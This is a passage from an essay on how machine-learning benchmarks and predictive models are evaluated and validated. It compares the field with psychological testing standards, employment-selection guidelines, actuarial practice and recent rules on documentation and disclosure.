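In 2006 David Hand, the statistician who had criticized reject inference, argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that much of the apparent improvement in prediction methods might not survive outside the laboratory. Simple methods usually deliver most of the possible gain. On one standard dataset about diabetes, always guessing the commoner answer was wrong 35% of the time, a simple linear method 22.1% and the best published method 19.8%. The linear method therefore achieved

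(35 − 22.1) / (35 − 19.8) = 85%

of the available improvement, and this was the lowest figure for the ten datasets in Hand's comparison. The other 2.3 points could easily disappear if the population changed, the labels contained errors or the sample was selected. They could also reflect how hard the researchers had worked on their own method. Bradley Efron had made that last point in reply to Breiman, noting how easy it is to cheat by accident, for example by putting less effort into the dull old standard than into its exciting new challenger.

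Hand's warning still applies to small leads, but later progress was too large for wrong labels and lucky tuning to explain. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, where each program could make five guesses per picture, a neural network had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

The held-out test made such progress possible to recognize, and it was a real advance over judging a model by how well it fits the data it was built on. Suppose n test cases are a random sample, and developers choose k models without looking at the test results. Then, with probability of at least 1 − δ, every model's measured error rate is within

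√(ln(2k / δ) / (2n))

of its true error rate on cases from the same source. With 10,000 test cases, 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, that is 2.3 percentage points. For a million models it is only 3.0. The guarantee covers any model, however complicated, and requires no theory of how the outcomes arise. Many regressions in social science journals have never faced a comparable check.

In practice, developers do look at the results and adjust their models, so the guarantee no longer holds and the worst case is much worse. The worst case seems to be rare. Engstrom and colleagues note that researchers who rebuilt test sets for ImageNet and other image benchmarks generally found lower accuracy but little sign that developers had overfitted the old tests. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues also found little sign of overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. One reason may be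 that successful models resemble each other, so a thousand of them explore fewer possibilities than a thousand unrelated models would. Hoadley gave a business example in which a large credit-scoring formula at Fair, Isaac beat a smaller, more traditional one on the original test sample and on samples taken one, two and three years later.

Hardt has built a defense of benchmarks on such findings. If a benchmark is mainly for comparing models, it works as long as their ranking holds on other datasets, even when their accuracies don't. In 2024 Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt tested this with ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but with different classes and noisier labels. The main types of image model, retrained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

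This defense works best for models trained on the same data, as image models were for years. Companies that build language models choose their own training text, and some of it may resemble the test. In another 2024 paper, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt gave older and newer language models the same extra training on a task before testing them. The newer models' advantage over older ones with similar training compute then largely disappeared. A ranking can also be stable even when the label is badly chosen, as cost was in the hospital software.

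### Psychologists who skipped validation

Machine learning could not simply have copied good practice from psychology, because psychologists often neglected it too. Schimmack gives an example from a 2015 study in which mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well children listened and how organized they were. When two people rated the same quality in a child, their ratings correlated 0.42 on average, only slightly higher than the 0.40 average when one rated listening and the other rated organization. By Campbell and Fiske's test, there was almost no evidence that the two questions measured different things, although clinicians treat problems with listening and organization as separate symptoms.

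Schimmack cites studies suggesting that only 30% to 50% of the variance in rating scales reflects what they are meant to measure. Many articles merely state that a measure has been validated, or report its reliability as if that showed it was valid. Schimmack sees industrial and organizational psychology as an exception, because its researchers have estimated how much of the variance is valid. They study tests that an employer may have to defend in court, which probably gave them more reason to check.

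### What testers and actuaries have to show

The older fields had turned some of their lessons into duties outside research. American psychologists published technical recommendations for tests in 1954, and educational organizations followed in 1955. Three associations have since issued the *Standards* jointly. Under the 2014 edition, test developers should state each intended interpretation of a score, provide evidence for it, and report how precise the scores are. They should also warn users if nobody has checked a likely interpretation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that anyone who reports a single score for a test should show that the test's internal structure supports doing so. A company that followed these rules could not announce a "reasoning" score without evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning. The *Standards* are not law, but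 courts and test buyers use them to judge tests.

Under the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, an employer whose hiring procedure selects one group much less often than another must generally justify the procedure, usually with evidence that it is related to the job. If that evidence is a correlation with job performance, the performance measure should reflect important work. Supervisors' ratings need careful design, and the selection scores must not influence them. As far as feasible, the people studied should resemble the candidates normally available for the job. These provisions cover the criterion problem, contamination and selection bias, and they apply to a model that screens applications as much as to a written test.

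Federal enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. Rejected applicants can still sue on that basis, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

Test buyers can also read independent reviews. Oscar Buros, an American educator, began publishing the *Mental Measurements Yearbook* in 1938, and outside experts still assess commercial tests for its successors. To get a review, a publisher has to supply enough technical documentation. The reviewers can't stop anyone from selling bad tests, and in the 1960s Buros admitted how hard it had been to discourage people from using them.

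Actuaries qualify through years of examinations, whereas nobody needs a qualification to publish a benchmark or to train a model that ranks patients. American actuaries must also follow written standards of practice. One requires them to check, where practical, whether their data are reasonable and consistent, and to disclose limitations that could affect the result. Another covers credibility, the insurer's version of Kelley's formula. State regulators require a qualified actuary's signed opinion on an insurer's reserves, and a professional body can discipline an actuary who signs carelessly.

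A licensing rule that let only certified people publish test results would have slowed machine learning, which advanced quickly partly because newcomers could join a common task without anyone's permission. The *Standards* also did not prevent the weak measures that Schimmack describes. The case for such duties is stronger where a score decides what happens to someone.

### Datasheets, checklists and released answers

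Machine-learning researchers have written substitutes for some of these rules, including datasheets for datasets and model cards. Since 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has asked authors to complete a checklist that covers limitations and error bars, though they may answer "no" if they explain why. In 2024, Anka Reuel and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks against 46 recommended practices and found that more than half did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant.

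Datasheets and model cards mostly require disclosure, while the *Standards* require an argument that the measure is valid. A hospital-software company could write an honest datasheet saying that its label is next year's cost, and a complete model card reporting how accurately the model predicts it, without having to show that cost is a good measure of need.

Many developers don't disclose even that much. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues examined tens of thousands of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Fewer than half had a model card. About one card in six had a section on the model's limitations, and a similar share had one on its evaluation. The most downloaded models were better documented.

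Legal requirements for training data were patchy in 2026. Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data. The EU's AI Act sets much stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. Their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for hiring software.

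New York City's law on automated hiring tools is another case of partial borrowing. Since 2023 employers have had to publish an independent audit that compares selection rates by sex and race, much as the 1978 guidelines do. But the city left out the second half of the guidelines, so no one has to show that the tool predicts good work. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

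*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that anyone who reports a benchmark score should also release each question, the exact input the model received, its answer and the score for that answer, unless a legal or ethical obstacle prevents it. Every benchmark run already produces this information, but developers usually discard it after computing the average. With it, outside researchers could look for wrong answer keys, questions that no longer separate good models from bad ones, and signs that a benchmark measures several things at once. An average can't show whether scores rose because models became more capable or because the questions had leaked.

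Publishing the questions can cause leaks. The paper considers this manageable, but publication conflicts with the secrecy that NIST maintained. Testing companies have faced the same conflict since 1979, when New York State passed a law requiring them to release the questions and answers of college entrance exams after each scored test, so they had to keep writing new ones. A benchmark's builders could likewise publish each set of questions when they retire it, but they would then have to pay for a replacement. No general law required AI developers to publish retired questions in 2026.
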